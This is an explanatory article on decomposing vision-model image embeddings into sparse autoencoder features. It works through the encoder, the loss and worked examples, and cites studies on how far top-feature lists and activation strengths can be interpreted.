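# Decomposing image embeddings into sparse features and judging whether people can interpret them

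## What does it mean to decompose an image embedding into sparse features?

An image embedding is a list of numbers that a computer vision model uses to represent a picture. The list usually has several hundred entries or more. Similar pictures get similar lists, so software can compare embeddings to find related photographs, sort pictures into classes or match a picture with a caption. The individual entries have no obvious meaning.

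Decomposing an image embedding into sparse features means rewriting it as a weighted sum of a few parts drawn from a large set of possible parts. Researchers hope that people can name these parts, for example as a dog, snow or a watermark in the corner. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that researchers train on the embeddings of a larger, already trained model. The idea dates from the 1990s, when Bruno Olshausen and David Field worked out sparse coding for natural images and obtained small, localised filters much like the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex, as Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) recount in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Interpretability researchers began using SAEs on language models around 2023, and on vision models soon afterwards.

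### Where the embedding comes from

Most of these models are vision transformers, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. A vision transformer cuts the picture into equal squares called patches, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. It multiplies each patch's pixel values by a learned matrix to get a vector, then adds a second learned vector for the patch's position. It also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence, which corresponds to no part of the picture. The sequence then passes through a stack of layers, 12 in the paper's smallest model and 32 in its largest. In each layer, self-attention mixes information between all the vectors, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. By the last layer the class token has gathered information from the whole picture, and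 its final state serves as the representation of the image. Every vector has the same width in every layer, 768 numbers in the smallest model and 1,280 in the largest.

What the numbers encode depends on the training, and two models recur in work on sparse features. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the first, OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for texts, and each ends in a learned matrix that projects its output into a common space. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text (the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way). Training raises the similarity of the true pairs and lowers that of the mismatched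 ones, so a photograph of a dog in snow ends up near the sentence that describes it.

Meta's DINOv2 learned from images alone. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) argue in *DINOv2* that captions only approximate what is in a picture, so training on text limits what the model retains. They assembled 142 million images and trained a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher", which is a running average of earlier versions of the student. In one part of the training, the two networks receive different crops of the same picture, and the student's output for the class token must match the teacher's. Another part hides some patches from the student, which must match the teacher's output for those patches. So the class token and the patch vectors each have their own training signal, and neither signal uses text.

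An SAE can take its input from several points in such a model, and the choice affects what a feature can mean.

The obvious vector to decompose is the model's final image embedding. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) decomposes CLIP's final output, which has 768 numbers in the larger of the two models it studies. CLIP embeds text in the same space, so one can compare a feature directly with the embedding of a word.

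One can also take the class token from an earlier layer. It already represents the whole image, but later layers haven't transformed it yet, and in CLIP it hasn't been projected into the space shared with text. According to *Sparse CLIP* (2026), most SAEs for CLIP work on the image encoder's internal vectors rather than the shared embedding.

Patch vectors are the remaining option, and they give features a location. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) trained two SAEs on DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, one on patch vectors from the second-to-last layer and the other on the final class token. A patch-level SAE produces 196 lists for a picture with 196 patches, so researchers have to choose how to merge them into one. Chiaburu and colleagues take each feature's highest activation across the patches. This is reasonable, but a feature that fires on a single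 patch can then count as much as one that fires across the whole picture.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

The direct way to interpret an embedding would be to ask what each entry stands for. An entry of the embedding, or a unit inside the network, is called a neuron. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many do not. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons?* shows a neuron in a vision model that activates strongly on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which have no known visual property in common. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites three bodies of work that each found polysemantic neurons in vision models.

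A widely accepted explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If each concept gets one of these directions, the concepts interfere with one another a little, but this does little harm as long as few of them are present at once. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with small networks that had to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were rarely active, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions, with some interference between them. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that once features outnumber neurons, each feature can't have a neuron of its own.

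A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, however. Three concepts in a three-dimensional space can make all three neurons polysemantic if their directions don't line up with the axes. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a result by Lecomte and colleagues that training can also produce polysemantic neurons by accident, through noise or the penalties engineers add to training.

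Behind superposition stands a more general assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that concepts correspond to directions in the space of embeddings, and that the embedding of a picture is roughly the sum of the directions of whatever the picture contains, each multiplied by a strength. If this is right, the neurons are merely an awkward set of axes, and the task is to find better ones. (Chiaburu and colleagues treat this hypothesis and superposition as one and the same. It is clearer to keep them apart, since directions could add up without outnumbering the neurons.)

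The hypothesis makes two claims. The first, that an embedding is close to a sum of a few directions from a large set, can be measured. The second, that those directions are the concepts a person would pick out, is less secure. Chiaburu and colleagues list the conditions that researchers usually optimise for: more directions than dimensions, directions nearly at right angles, and few of them active at a time. They argue that these conditions are at most necessary, since a dictionary can meet all three without any entry matching a human concept. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, likewise hold that neither an SAE's design nor how well it rebuilds the embedding is enough to infer whether its features match human concepts. There is also evidence that the first claim does not always hold, since some features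 with a clear meaning have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an embedding $x$ and computes a list of activations $z$, one for each feature. The decoder takes the activations and tries to rebuild the embedding:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

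The vector $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a kind of average embedding. Subtracting it centres the data, so the features describe how this picture differs from a typical one. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives each feature a weighted sum of the centred entries, $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts each sum, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of the results to zero. In the simplest case, $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

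The decoder is where the decomposition becomes visible. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $d_k$ of one feature, so the rebuilt embedding is a plain sum:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m$$

The full set of directions is called the dictionary. It normally has more entries than the embedding has dimensions. Zaigrajew and colleagues used 8, 16 and 32 times as many, or 6,144 to 24,576 features for the 768-dimensional vector. Other methods take the directions from a fixed vocabulary of words instead of learning them. An image's decomposition consists of the features that are active on it and their activations.

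Training adjusts all these weights to make a single quantity, the loss, as small as possible over many embeddings. In its oldest form it reads

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the first term is the squared distance between the embedding and its reconstruction, and the second is the sum of all activations (the L1 norm) multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ buys shorter lists at the price of a worse reconstruction. The directions must have a fixed length, normally 1, because otherwise the network could escape the penalty with long directions and tiny activations. Neither term refers to anything a person would recognise. If the features turn out to be meaningful, it is because meaningful directions happen to be an economical way to rebuild the data.

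The common variants differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

- The ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty is the one just described.
- TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest activations for each input.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, K per input on average, so that a busy picture can use more features than a plain one.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for every feature, below which the activation becomes zero, and penalises the number of active features directly.
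- Matryoshka SAEs learn nested dictionaries, in which a small group of features must already give a rough reconstruction and larger groups refine it.

Zaigrajew and colleagues built their own Matryoshka version, which applies TopK several times, doubling K at each level, and adds up the errors. They wanted to avoid the known problems that TopK imposes the same number of active features on every image and that the L1 penalty makes activations too small. The L1 penalty has this effect because, when a single feature with true activation $a$ is reconstructed on its own, the loss $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. Every activation is therefore too low by the same amount, and the weakest ones become zero.

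Three measures describe the result. L0 is the average number of features active on an input. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the embeddings that the reconstructions recover. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the summed squared error to the summed squared distance of the embeddings from their mean. Papers also write it as $R^2$. A dead feature is active on no image in the dataset.

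Reducing L0, the number of active features, tends to reduce explained variance. When Zaigrajew and colleagues tested SAEs on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, TopK with K = 64 explained 82.8% of the variance and TopK with K = 256 explained 98.9%. A sparse autoencoder can still use many features at once. Chiaburu and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with 12,288 features and a very small $\lambda$ on patch vectors of at most 768 numbers, and about half of the features, some 6,000, were active on an average patch. Klotz and colleagues, by contrast, set K to 32 for most of their SAEs. Comparing L0 figures across papers requires checking the definition, because Zaigrajew and colleagues use "L0" for the share of activations that are zero, so a higher value means a sparser code.

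Dead features waste capacity, and whether a feature is dead depends on the data. The K = 64 dictionary had 335 dead features on its training set and none on ImageNet. TopK SAEs are often trained with an extra loss term that makes dead features reconstruct part of the remaining error, which can make them active again.

### A worked example

Take an embedding with only three dimensions and a dictionary with four directions, all of length 1:

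- dog: (1, 0, 0)
- snow: (0, 1, 0)
- dog in snow: (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- watermark: (0, 0, 1)

A photograph has the centred embedding (3, 4, 0.5). One exact decomposition is 5 "dog in snow" + 0.5 "watermark", where the first term is (3, 4, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 0.5). But 3 "dog" + 4 "snow" + 0.5 "watermark" gives the same vector, so both codes have a reconstruction error of zero.

| | First code | Second code |
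|---|---|---|
| Activations | 5 dog in snow, 0.5 watermark | 4 snow, 3 dog, 0.5 watermark |
| Number of active features | 2 | 3 |
| Sum of activations (L1) | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Strongest feature | dog in snow | snow |
| Share of squared length it recovers alone | 99.0% | 63.4% |

The last row comes from squaring lengths. The squared length of the embedding is 9 + 16 + 0.25 = 25.25. "Dog in snow" at strength 5 accounts for 25 of that, and "snow" at strength 4 accounts for 16.

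The errors are equal, so the first code has the lower loss because its L1 penalty is lower. There are infinitely many exact codes between the two. A code with $a$ units of "dog in snow" has $3 - 0.6a$ of "dog" and $4 - 0.8a$ of "snow", and its activations, including 0.5 for the watermark, add up to $7.5 - 0.4a$. This total falls until $a$ reaches 5, where "dog" and "snow" are both zero. With $\lambda = 1$, the code that minimizes the full loss is 4.5 of "dog in snow" and nothing else, because the penalty reduces each activation by 0.5 and the watermark's was only 0.5.

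The encoder has to arrive at such a code in one pass. It cannot simply measure how far the embedding extends along each direction: that would give 3, 4, 5 and 0.5, all four features would switch on, and the sum would overshoot to (6, 8, 0.5). It needs weights that make features exclude one another. With $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ for the three centred entries, these would do:

- dog: $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - \tfrac{3}{4}x_2)$
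- snow: $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - \tfrac{4}{3}x_1)$
- dog in snow: $\text{ReLU}(\tfrac{5}{3}x_1 + \tfrac{5}{4}x_2 - 5)$
- watermark: $\text{ReLU}(x_3)$

This encoder represents an image of a dog on grass, embedded at (3, 0, 0), as 3 times the "dog" feature. It gives the photograph at (3, 4, 0.5) the first code, in which the "dog" feature is zero even though the picture contains a dog.

Real SAEs show the same behaviour, and Klotz and colleagues list the names for it. In feature composition, concepts that often occur together merge into one feature, such as "dog in snow". In feature absorption, a general feature such as "dog" does not activate in cases that a more specific feature covers. In feature splitting, one concept splits into several features.

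Neither code is the true one, because the result depends on the dictionary and the sparsity rule. If the dictionary doesn't contain "dog in snow", only the second code is exact. If it does, and TopK with K = 3 replaces the L1 penalty, the loss no longer distinguishes between the two codes, since both are exact and within the limit. At K = 2, only the first code is exact. The dictionary itself depends on the training images, and its rarer entries can change from one training run to the next, as Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*. A person who reads only the top line of the decomposition could therefore see "dog in snow" under one set of choices and "snow" under another, for the same photograph and embedding.

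## What does the list of strongest features for one image show, and what does it leave out?

Reading a single image takes four steps:

1. Run the image through the vision model and take the vector from the same point that supplied the SAE's training data.
2. Pass the vector through the SAE's encoder, which returns one activation per feature, most of them zero.
3. Sort the active features from strongest to weakest.
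4. For each feature near the top, open its top-activating images (the images in some dataset on which that feature is most active) and look for what they have in common.

The last step requires running the encoder over a whole dataset beforehand and storing the highest-scoring images for every feature. A reader therefore sees each concept only in the forms this dataset contains.

Several public demos automate the procedure. In *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoder (MSAE) Example*, which accompanies the work of Zaigrajew and colleagues, a visitor uploads a picture and sees its most active concepts. Another demo's code limits the display to five features, with four example images each, although dozens of features may be active.

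### Guessing a hidden picture

In 2024 Hugo Fry trained an SAE on the class token of a large CLIP vision transformer. He chose the class token to get features about the whole image, and a late layer to get abstract ones. He used ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. On average 26 features were active per image, and the reconstructions explained 86% of the variance.

Fry showed each feature through its 16 top-activating images, and many of the sets had an obvious theme. One set showed animals eating other animals. Another had the theme of Italy and included a photograph of a dog with a watermark ending in ".it". These examples are weak evidence about the whole dictionary, because Fry picked a few favourites from some 65,000 features.

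Fry's web app also contained a game in which players see only the features active on a hidden image and guess what the image is. One commenter argued that this was the only interpretability result in the post that nobody could dismiss as cherry-picked, and that it belonged at the front. The game shows the features that rank highest on the hidden image, including any unreadable ones, whereas a researcher chooses which features to show in a gallery. Fry agreed that he should have emphasized the game more.

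The commenter was right about selection, but Fry published no success rate, so the only evidence from the game is the impressions of the people who played it. A rate would also be hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the guesses were. One readable feature is enough to tell a terrier from a mushroom, but telling apart two of ImageNet's 118 dog classes would take more. A correct guess also tests the list as a whole, not each feature, so a player who recognises two features out of ten can get the picture right even if the other eight mean nothing to them.

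People playing the game also learn little about the rest of the dictionary. Fry found that the vast majority of his features belonged to one cluster. These features had low average activations and fired rarely, on images of unrelated classes. Their encoder weights were so similar that he regarded the whole cluster as a single feature. Sorting by activation moves such features down an image's list, so the features at the top can be interpretable even when most of the dictionary isn't.

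The number of active features also varies a lot from image to image around the average of 26. In a smaller SAE with about the same average, Fry found an image that activated 6,458 features, or 39% of the dictionary, so a list of the top five would show less than a thousandth of them.

### Several features for one subject

In *Case Study*, Gytis Daujotas (2024) describes an SAE he trained on CLIP's final embeddings of 5 million images from LAION-2B, a large collection of captioned pictures from the web. The SAE had 81,920 features, 64 for each of the embedding's 1,280 dimensions. About 26% of the features were dead, which left 60,620. An average image had about 60 active features, and the reconstructions explained 65% of the variance.

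An earlier SAE by Daujotas, presented in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* (2024), explained 88% of the variance on ImageNet. He thinks the figure fell because LAION's images are more varied and so harder to compress. That is plausible, but the two numbers are not really comparable. As a commenter on the earlier post pointed out, explained variance is only meaningful at a given L0, and the post didn't give one.

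Daujotas's lists often contained many features that seemed to represent the same thing, such as several for cats or patterns. He argues that each encodes a particular nuance of the subject, so they are not redundant. He found that sparser SAEs use fewer, more generic features per subject and reconstruct the embedding less well. One would expect this from the loss, because extra features for the coat or pose of a particular cat in a photograph reduce the error left by a generic cat feature, if the sparsity rule allows them.

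Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that training can favour fragments of a concept over the whole concept, because the fragments may reconstruct the data better when the number of active features is fixed.

The loss for an SAE on patch vectors treats each patch separately and ignores its position in the picture, so nothing in training favours using one feature for all of an object. The feature that is supposed to detect the object can therefore miss parts of it. Mencattini and colleagues added terms to the loss that encourage neighbouring patches to share features while leaving room for local detail. On synthetic data, where they knew the true dictionary, this improved the recovery of concepts in 288 of 300 settings.

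The patch problem can't explain the lists that Daujotas saw, because his SAE gets a single vector per image, but the argument about fragments could. A reader has to judge whether five cat features are five nuances or five fragments by looking at the images for each one.

The number of features per subject also affects the ranking. A subject spread over several features can end up below a background that has only one. Daujotas's remedy is to group the active features of an image and treat each group as a unit:

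1. Encode the image and keep the active features, each with a direction $F_j$ and an activation $A_j$.
2. Rescale every direction to length 1.
3. Sort the directions into $k$ groups with spherical k-means, and repeat this for a range of values of $k$. The algorithm assigns each direction to the group centre nearest in angle, moves each centre to the average direction of its members, and continues until the groups settle. Strongly active features count for more in the average.
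4. Add up the activations in each group, which gives its activation mass. Choose the largest $k$ for which every group reaches a minimum mass $\tau$.

In symbols, with $C_i$ for the groups:

$$k = \max\Big\{k' : \min_i \sum_{j \in C_i} A_j \ge \tau\Big\}$$

Daujotas found thresholds of 20 and 5 most useful, though he notes that the right value depends on the SAE.

An invented example shows how the choice works. Suppose a photograph of a leopard has six active features: tall grass (18), big cat (15), spotted coat (11), shallow focus (7), whiskers (4) and dry savanna (3). Suppose also that k-means groups them as follows:

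| Groups | Activation mass of each group | Smallest mass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | leopard 30, surroundings and focus 28 | 28 |
| 3 | leopard 30, surroundings 21, focus 7 | 7 |
| 4 | cat and coat 26, surroundings 21, focus 7, whiskers 4 | 4 |
| 5 | cat and coat 26, grass 18, focus 7, whiskers 4, savanna 3 | 3 |
| 6 | every feature on its own | 3 |

A threshold of 5 gives three groups and a threshold of 20 gives two. The leopard group comes first in both cases, with a mass of 30, while the list of single features starts with tall grass. But the higher threshold groups image focus with the vegetation, and a reader would probably call that group "grass" and overlook the blur.

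The method assumes that activation mass is a reasonable proxy for importance. Daujotas believes it is, based on how generated pictures change when he alters the activations. He reports that many groups divide images into fairly natural parts. But he examined images he expected to be interesting, and he acknowledges that this could miss unexpected behaviour. Fry's game avoids choosing features by hand, but Daujotas's choice of images reintroduces selection.

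### How much a few features retain

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, measured what is preserved when only a few features are kept. They trained Matryoshka SAEs on embeddings of 909,873 two-dimensional images from 1,844 CT and MRI scans. The embeddings came from two vision models, BiomedParse (for biomedical images) and DINOv3 (general-purpose).

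One test measured how well classifiers could identify the anatomy in the images, using ROC-AUC. This is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random image that shows a structure than to a random image that doesn't. Guessing gives an ROC-AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1. The full embeddings reached 0.907 with BiomedParse and 0.912 with DINOv3. Ten sparse features recovered 87.8% of this performance for BiomedParse and 82.4% for DINOv3, and adding more features brought diminishing gains.

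These percentages overstate how much the ten features preserve, because guessing has an AUC of 0.5, which is already 55% of 0.907. The BiomedParse figure corresponds to an AUC of about 0.80. Measured from 0.5, the ten features kept roughly 73% of the full embedding's advantage over guessing for BiomedParse and about 61% for DINOv3. That is still a lot for ten numbers in place of 1,536 or 1,024.

The retrieval test is closer to what a person reads. Wesp and colleagues define an image's sparse fingerprint as its $k$ most active features with their activations, which is simply the top of the list. For each of 1,000 test images they retrieved the five images with the most similar fingerprints. They then measured how similar these were to the original in the full embedding space, as a mean cosine similarity:

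| Compared by | BiomedParse | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 feature | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 5 features | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 10 features | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| 20 features | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Full embedding | 0.98 | 0.89 |

Before rounding, five features gave 0.954 against 0.976 for BiomedParse, or 97.7% of the full quality. For DINOv3 the share was 92.8%.

The BiomedParse result is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how similar the embeddings of two random images would be. If all the model's embeddings lie close together, even a poor match gets a high score, and the 0.93 from a single feature suggests that this may be happening. Near-duplicates may also raise the scores. Each scan contributes almost 500 images on average, neighbouring slices look much alike, and the paper doesn't mention excluding slices of the same scan from the results. The DINOv3 scores rise more steeply from one feature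 to five and are probably more informative.

With these reservations, the tests indicate that a short list of features keeps much of the information in an embedding, but they don't show that people can understand the list. Retrieval only compares numbers, so it would work just as well if each of the five features were a mixture that no one could name, as long as each feature responded similarly to similar images.

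As a control in the same study, Wesp and colleagues also trained SAEs on a BiomedParse model with random weights, which had learned nothing. Some of these SAEs explained up to 91.5% of the variance, but their features reached an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.65 in the anatomy tasks. A list of features can therefore reconstruct an embedding accurately and still contain little useful information if the embedding itself has little.

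The study relied on the dataset's organ labels and on descriptions written by a vision-language model to interpret individual features. It names expert evaluation as a key next step.

### What is missing from the list

Anyone who reads only the five or ten strongest features misses the weaker ones, which can together contribute more to the reconstruction. Suppose an image has 60 active SAE features, Daujotas's average, and that 5 of them have an activation of 6 and the other 55 an activation of 2. If all the feature directions are at right angles, the squared length of the reconstruction is 5 × 36 + 55 × 4 = 400. The 5 strong features supply 180 of this and the 55 weak ones supply 220.

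A reader can't always recover what the list leaves out by making it longer. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that when TopK SAEs were trained with a single value of K (the number of features kept), adding features in order of activation improved the reconstruction up to that K and slightly beyond, then made it substantially worse. A list from such an SAE is therefore usable from the top down only to about K features. Training with two values of K at once largely removed the problem.

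Even the complete list describes only the reconstruction. The embedding is the reconstruction plus an error, $x = \hat{x} + e$, and the error has no entry in the list and no top-activating images. In the example above, if the error is at right angles to the reconstruction, the embedding's squared length is 400 / 0.65, or about 615, and the error accounts for about 215 of it. The top five features then make up 29% of the embedding's squared length. The error's length is about 14.7, more than twice the activation of the strongest feature.

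In Daujotas's earlier SAE, the reconstruction error contained some "aesthetic information". The reconstructions explained 88% of the variance, but images generated from them looked worse because this information was missing. When he edited features, he added the error back in to preserve quality. Someone reading the list for such an image would see its subject but might learn little about what made it a good photograph.

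Other results also suggest that the error contains meaningful content:

- *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) compared several methods with 25%, 30% and 35% of the variance unexplained. As the error grew, the rebuilt embeddings gradually lost semantic information, both in which images were neighbours and in how well a simple classifier worked. Daujotas's second SAE, with 35% unexplained, had an error as large as the highest of these levels.
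- Zaigrajew and colleagues trained a classifier on CLIP embeddings and then gave it reconstructions instead. With reconstructions from the TopK SAE at K = 64, 7% of its predictions changed. With the more accurate ones at K = 256, only 1.3% did.

The size of the error is a poor guide to how much meaning it contains, though. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) rebuilds CLIP embeddings from a dictionary of words. Its reconstructions were often no closer to the originals than those from a random dictionary, yet they kept much of CLIP's accuracy in classifying images. The paper attributes this to non-semantic parts of the embedding that words can't express. A large error may therefore be mostly non-semantic, or it may contain what the reader is looking for.

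When Fry replaced CLIP's internal vector with the SAE's reconstruction, CLIP matched ImageNet pictures with their class names better than before, as measured by its training loss. A commenter guessed that the reconstruction error contained features useful for the wider internet but not for ImageNet. Fry agreed and suggested that small random errors might also push the embeddings of similar classes, such as dog breeds, further apart. Neither tested these explanations. If the commenter is right, the missing part would include features that training on ImageNet did not lead the SAE to learn.

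A dictionary's training data and design limit which features it can contain. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows that each type of SAE is built on assumptions about how a model arranges its concepts. The design of ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs assumes that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest. TopK SAEs are built on the assumption that concepts differ by angle and all have similar internal complexity. An SAE may fail to isolate a concept that doesn't fit its assumptions. *Projecting Assumptions* concludes that no single type is likely to suit every model.

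A reader cannot tell from the list when this happens, because the encoder returns activations for any image. The reader can compute the reconstruction error for that image, and an unusually large error is a reason for caution, but a small one does not prove that the dictionary has the right features. Suppose the three-dimensional example with the dog and the snow also had to represent a wolf, whose embedding points along (0.8, 0.6, 0). The dictionary has no "wolf" feature, but 0.35 "dog" plus 0.75 "dog in snow" gives exactly this vector. The error would be zero, and a reader of the list would conclude that the picture shows a dog.

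## What does the strength of an activation mean?

The photograph in the worked example had an activation of 5 for "dog in snow" and 0.5 for "watermark". People read a high activation in four ways:

- The feature supplies a large share of the reconstruction.
- The value is high for that feature, compared with its values on other images.
- The concept is probably in the picture.
- The concept is prominent in the picture.

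Only the reading about the reconstruction follows from how an SAE works. The others may hold for a particular feature, but someone has to check. The readings can also disagree. Suppose that the highest activation in a reference dataset is 20 for "dog in snow" and 0.5 for "watermark":

| Ranking rule | Dog in snow | Watermark | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | 5 | 0.5 | dog in snow |
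| Share of the reconstruction's squared length | 99% | 1% | dog in snow |
| Share of the feature's recorded maximum | 25% | 100% | watermark |
| Active or not | yes | yes | tie |

Ranking features by raw activation is better for finding what mostly makes up the embedding, such as when asking why a search engine treats two pictures as similar. Dividing each activation by the feature's maximum is better for finding what is unusual about a picture. Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on watermarks would want the watermark at the top of the list, even though it supplies only 1% of the squared length.

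### The share of the reconstruction

Squaring the activations gives correct shares only if the feature directions are at right angles. In general, the squared length of the reconstruction (measured from the average embedding) is

$$\Big\lVert \sum_k z_k d_k \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_k z_k^2 + 2\sum_{j<k} z_j z_k\,(d_j \cdot d_k)$$

The last term comes from the overlap between directions. Ignoring the watermark, another exact code for the same photograph is 2.5 "dog in snow", 2 "snow" and 1.5 "dog". The squared activations add up to 12.5, but the squared length of the reconstruction is 25. The other 12.5 comes from the overlap of "dog in snow" with "dog" and "snow". Multiplying each activation by the reconstruction's component along that feature's direction divides the squared length among the features, with 50% for "dog in snow", 32% for "snow" and 18% for "dog".

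In the CLIP dictionaries of Zaigrajew and colleagues, the average cosine similarity between two feature directions was only 0.002 to 0.003. Several cat features active on one photograph could still overlap strongly without noticeably changing that average, because the smallest dictionary for the larger CLIP model contains nearly 19 million pairs of features.

A large share of the reconstruction may also have little to do with what the picture shows. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes patch vectors from a vision model in which a single direction held 96.2% of the variance and the longest vector was 57 times as long as the median. An SAE left 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but the paper's separate measure of error in the content was 34%, almost exactly the result of dividing that 1.3% by the 3.8% of variance outside the dominant direction. A feature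 for that direction would have huge activations and top the list for the affected patches, even if it carried no information about the scene. The problem nearly disappeared in a model trained with registers, which are extra vectors that belong to no patch. In that model, the top direction held 4% of the variance, and the two error measures were 43% and 44%.

Daujotas's first feature library is a milder example. *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* reports that many of its top-activating features were about image borders, compression artefacts, and minute differences in light or shadow. Dogs, objects and background scenes ranked lower. The post doesn't define the ranking, so the top features may have activated unusually strongly or just often. It also describes the library as a whole, so border features may not rank highest for a given photograph.

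Daujotas also added each feature to a standard picture at 7.5 times its maximum activation. The features that barely changed the picture tended to represent text or fine compression artefacts. So a feature can have a high activation and still have little visible effect, though the image generator may just be bad at drawing artefacts.

### High for that feature

Dividing an activation by the recorded maximum makes the result depend on a single image. If someone adds a picture with a watermark activation of 2 to the reference dataset, the dog photograph's relative watermark activation drops from 100% to 25%. A percentile is more stable. It gives the share of the feature's active images that have a lower activation.

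Both rules favour features that are never strongly active. A feature whose highest activation is 0.02 reaches 100% of its maximum at 0.02. Most features in Fry's dictionary were weak and rarely active. He found them by plotting how often each feature fired, its average activation, and how mixed the classes of its images were. They differed from the other features most clearly in average activation, and they resembled a cluster that researchers at Anthropic had reported earlier.

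Counting dead features would not have revealed the problem, because none of Fry's features was dead on the 524,288 images he used. He suspected that the dictionary was too large for ImageNet, which has so many dog pictures that relatively few features could account for most of the reconstruction. But an SAE a quarter of the size produced very similar clusters. The smaller dictionary may still have been too large, or the problem may have another cause.

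This smaller SAE had 6,458 active features on one image, about 250 times its average, although the image did not contain that many concepts. The weak features have nearly identical encoder weights, so an embedding that raises one of them above zero can raise thousands at once.

Dividing by the maximum could bring the weak cluster to the top of an image's list, so anyone who uses that rule should first exclude features that have a tiny maximum or fire on very few images.

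Excluding features because they fire on many images is riskier. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied language-model features that were active on more than 10% of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). They removed the directions these features covered from the model's vectors and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no features that were active this often. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of less active features, the frequent ones appeared again. Some of them tracked a token's position in the sentence or paragraph, which is useful to a language model at every token. Features that fire on a large share of images may likewise represent something real in a vision model, even if they do little to distinguish one image from another.

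### Presence and prominence

The model is trained only to reconstruct embeddings accurately from a few features, so its activations are not probabilities. If "dog in snow" has an activation of 5 and "watermark" has 0.5, the dog in snow is not necessarily ten times as likely to be in the image. A concept can also be present when its feature has an activation of zero. The "dog" feature was zero on the photograph because the "dog in snow" feature already represented the dog.

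We need labelled images to turn activations into confidence. Suppose 1,000 images have a watermark activation between 0 and 0.1, and 120 of them have a watermark, while 50 images have an activation above 0.4, and 48 of those have a watermark. A weak activation then means a 12% chance of a watermark, and a strong one means a 96% chance. These rates hold only for images like those in the sample. In a collection where watermarks are rarer, the same activations would mean a lower chance of a watermark.

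Removing an object from an image tests whether a response depends on the object's presence. *LINE* (2026) includes this test for neurons in ResNet-50, a convolutional network (an older type of vision model than the transformer). An image generator removed a volcano from one picture and a steam train from another, leaving the rest of each scene in place. The activations of the neurons labelled with these objects dropped to near zero. This supports interpreting these two neurons' activations as signs that the object is present, but it doesn't show what an intermediate activation means.

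Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested how well the presence of concepts predicts the full range of a neuron's activations. They modelled a neuron as a weighted sum of probabilities, for example

$$s(x) = w_1\,P(\text{dog} \mid x) + w_2\,P(\text{pet} \mid x)$$

where a separate image-text model estimated how likely each concept was to be in picture $x$. The average correlation between the predictions and the real activations was 0.38 for ResNet-50 and between 0.22 and 0.50 across five networks. This was about twice as good as earlier methods that gave each neuron a single label. Still, a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation. The list of concepts may have lacked the right ones, or the activations may depend on things other than presence, such as size.

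The best evidence that the strength of an activation reflects how prominent something is in the image comes from Daujotas's image editing. He changed the activation of a feature, rebuilt the embedding, and generated an image from it. When he lowered the activation of a fog feature, the fog became less prominent. When he did the same for a subject such as an animal, the animal shrank until it disappeared.

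These are informal observations about selected features, without measurements. They also describe how changing an activation changes a picture, whereas a reader starts with a picture and looks at its activations. Even if lowering the dog activation shrinks the dog, a photograph of a small dog may not have a low dog activation. One could test this with photographs of the same dog at different distances.

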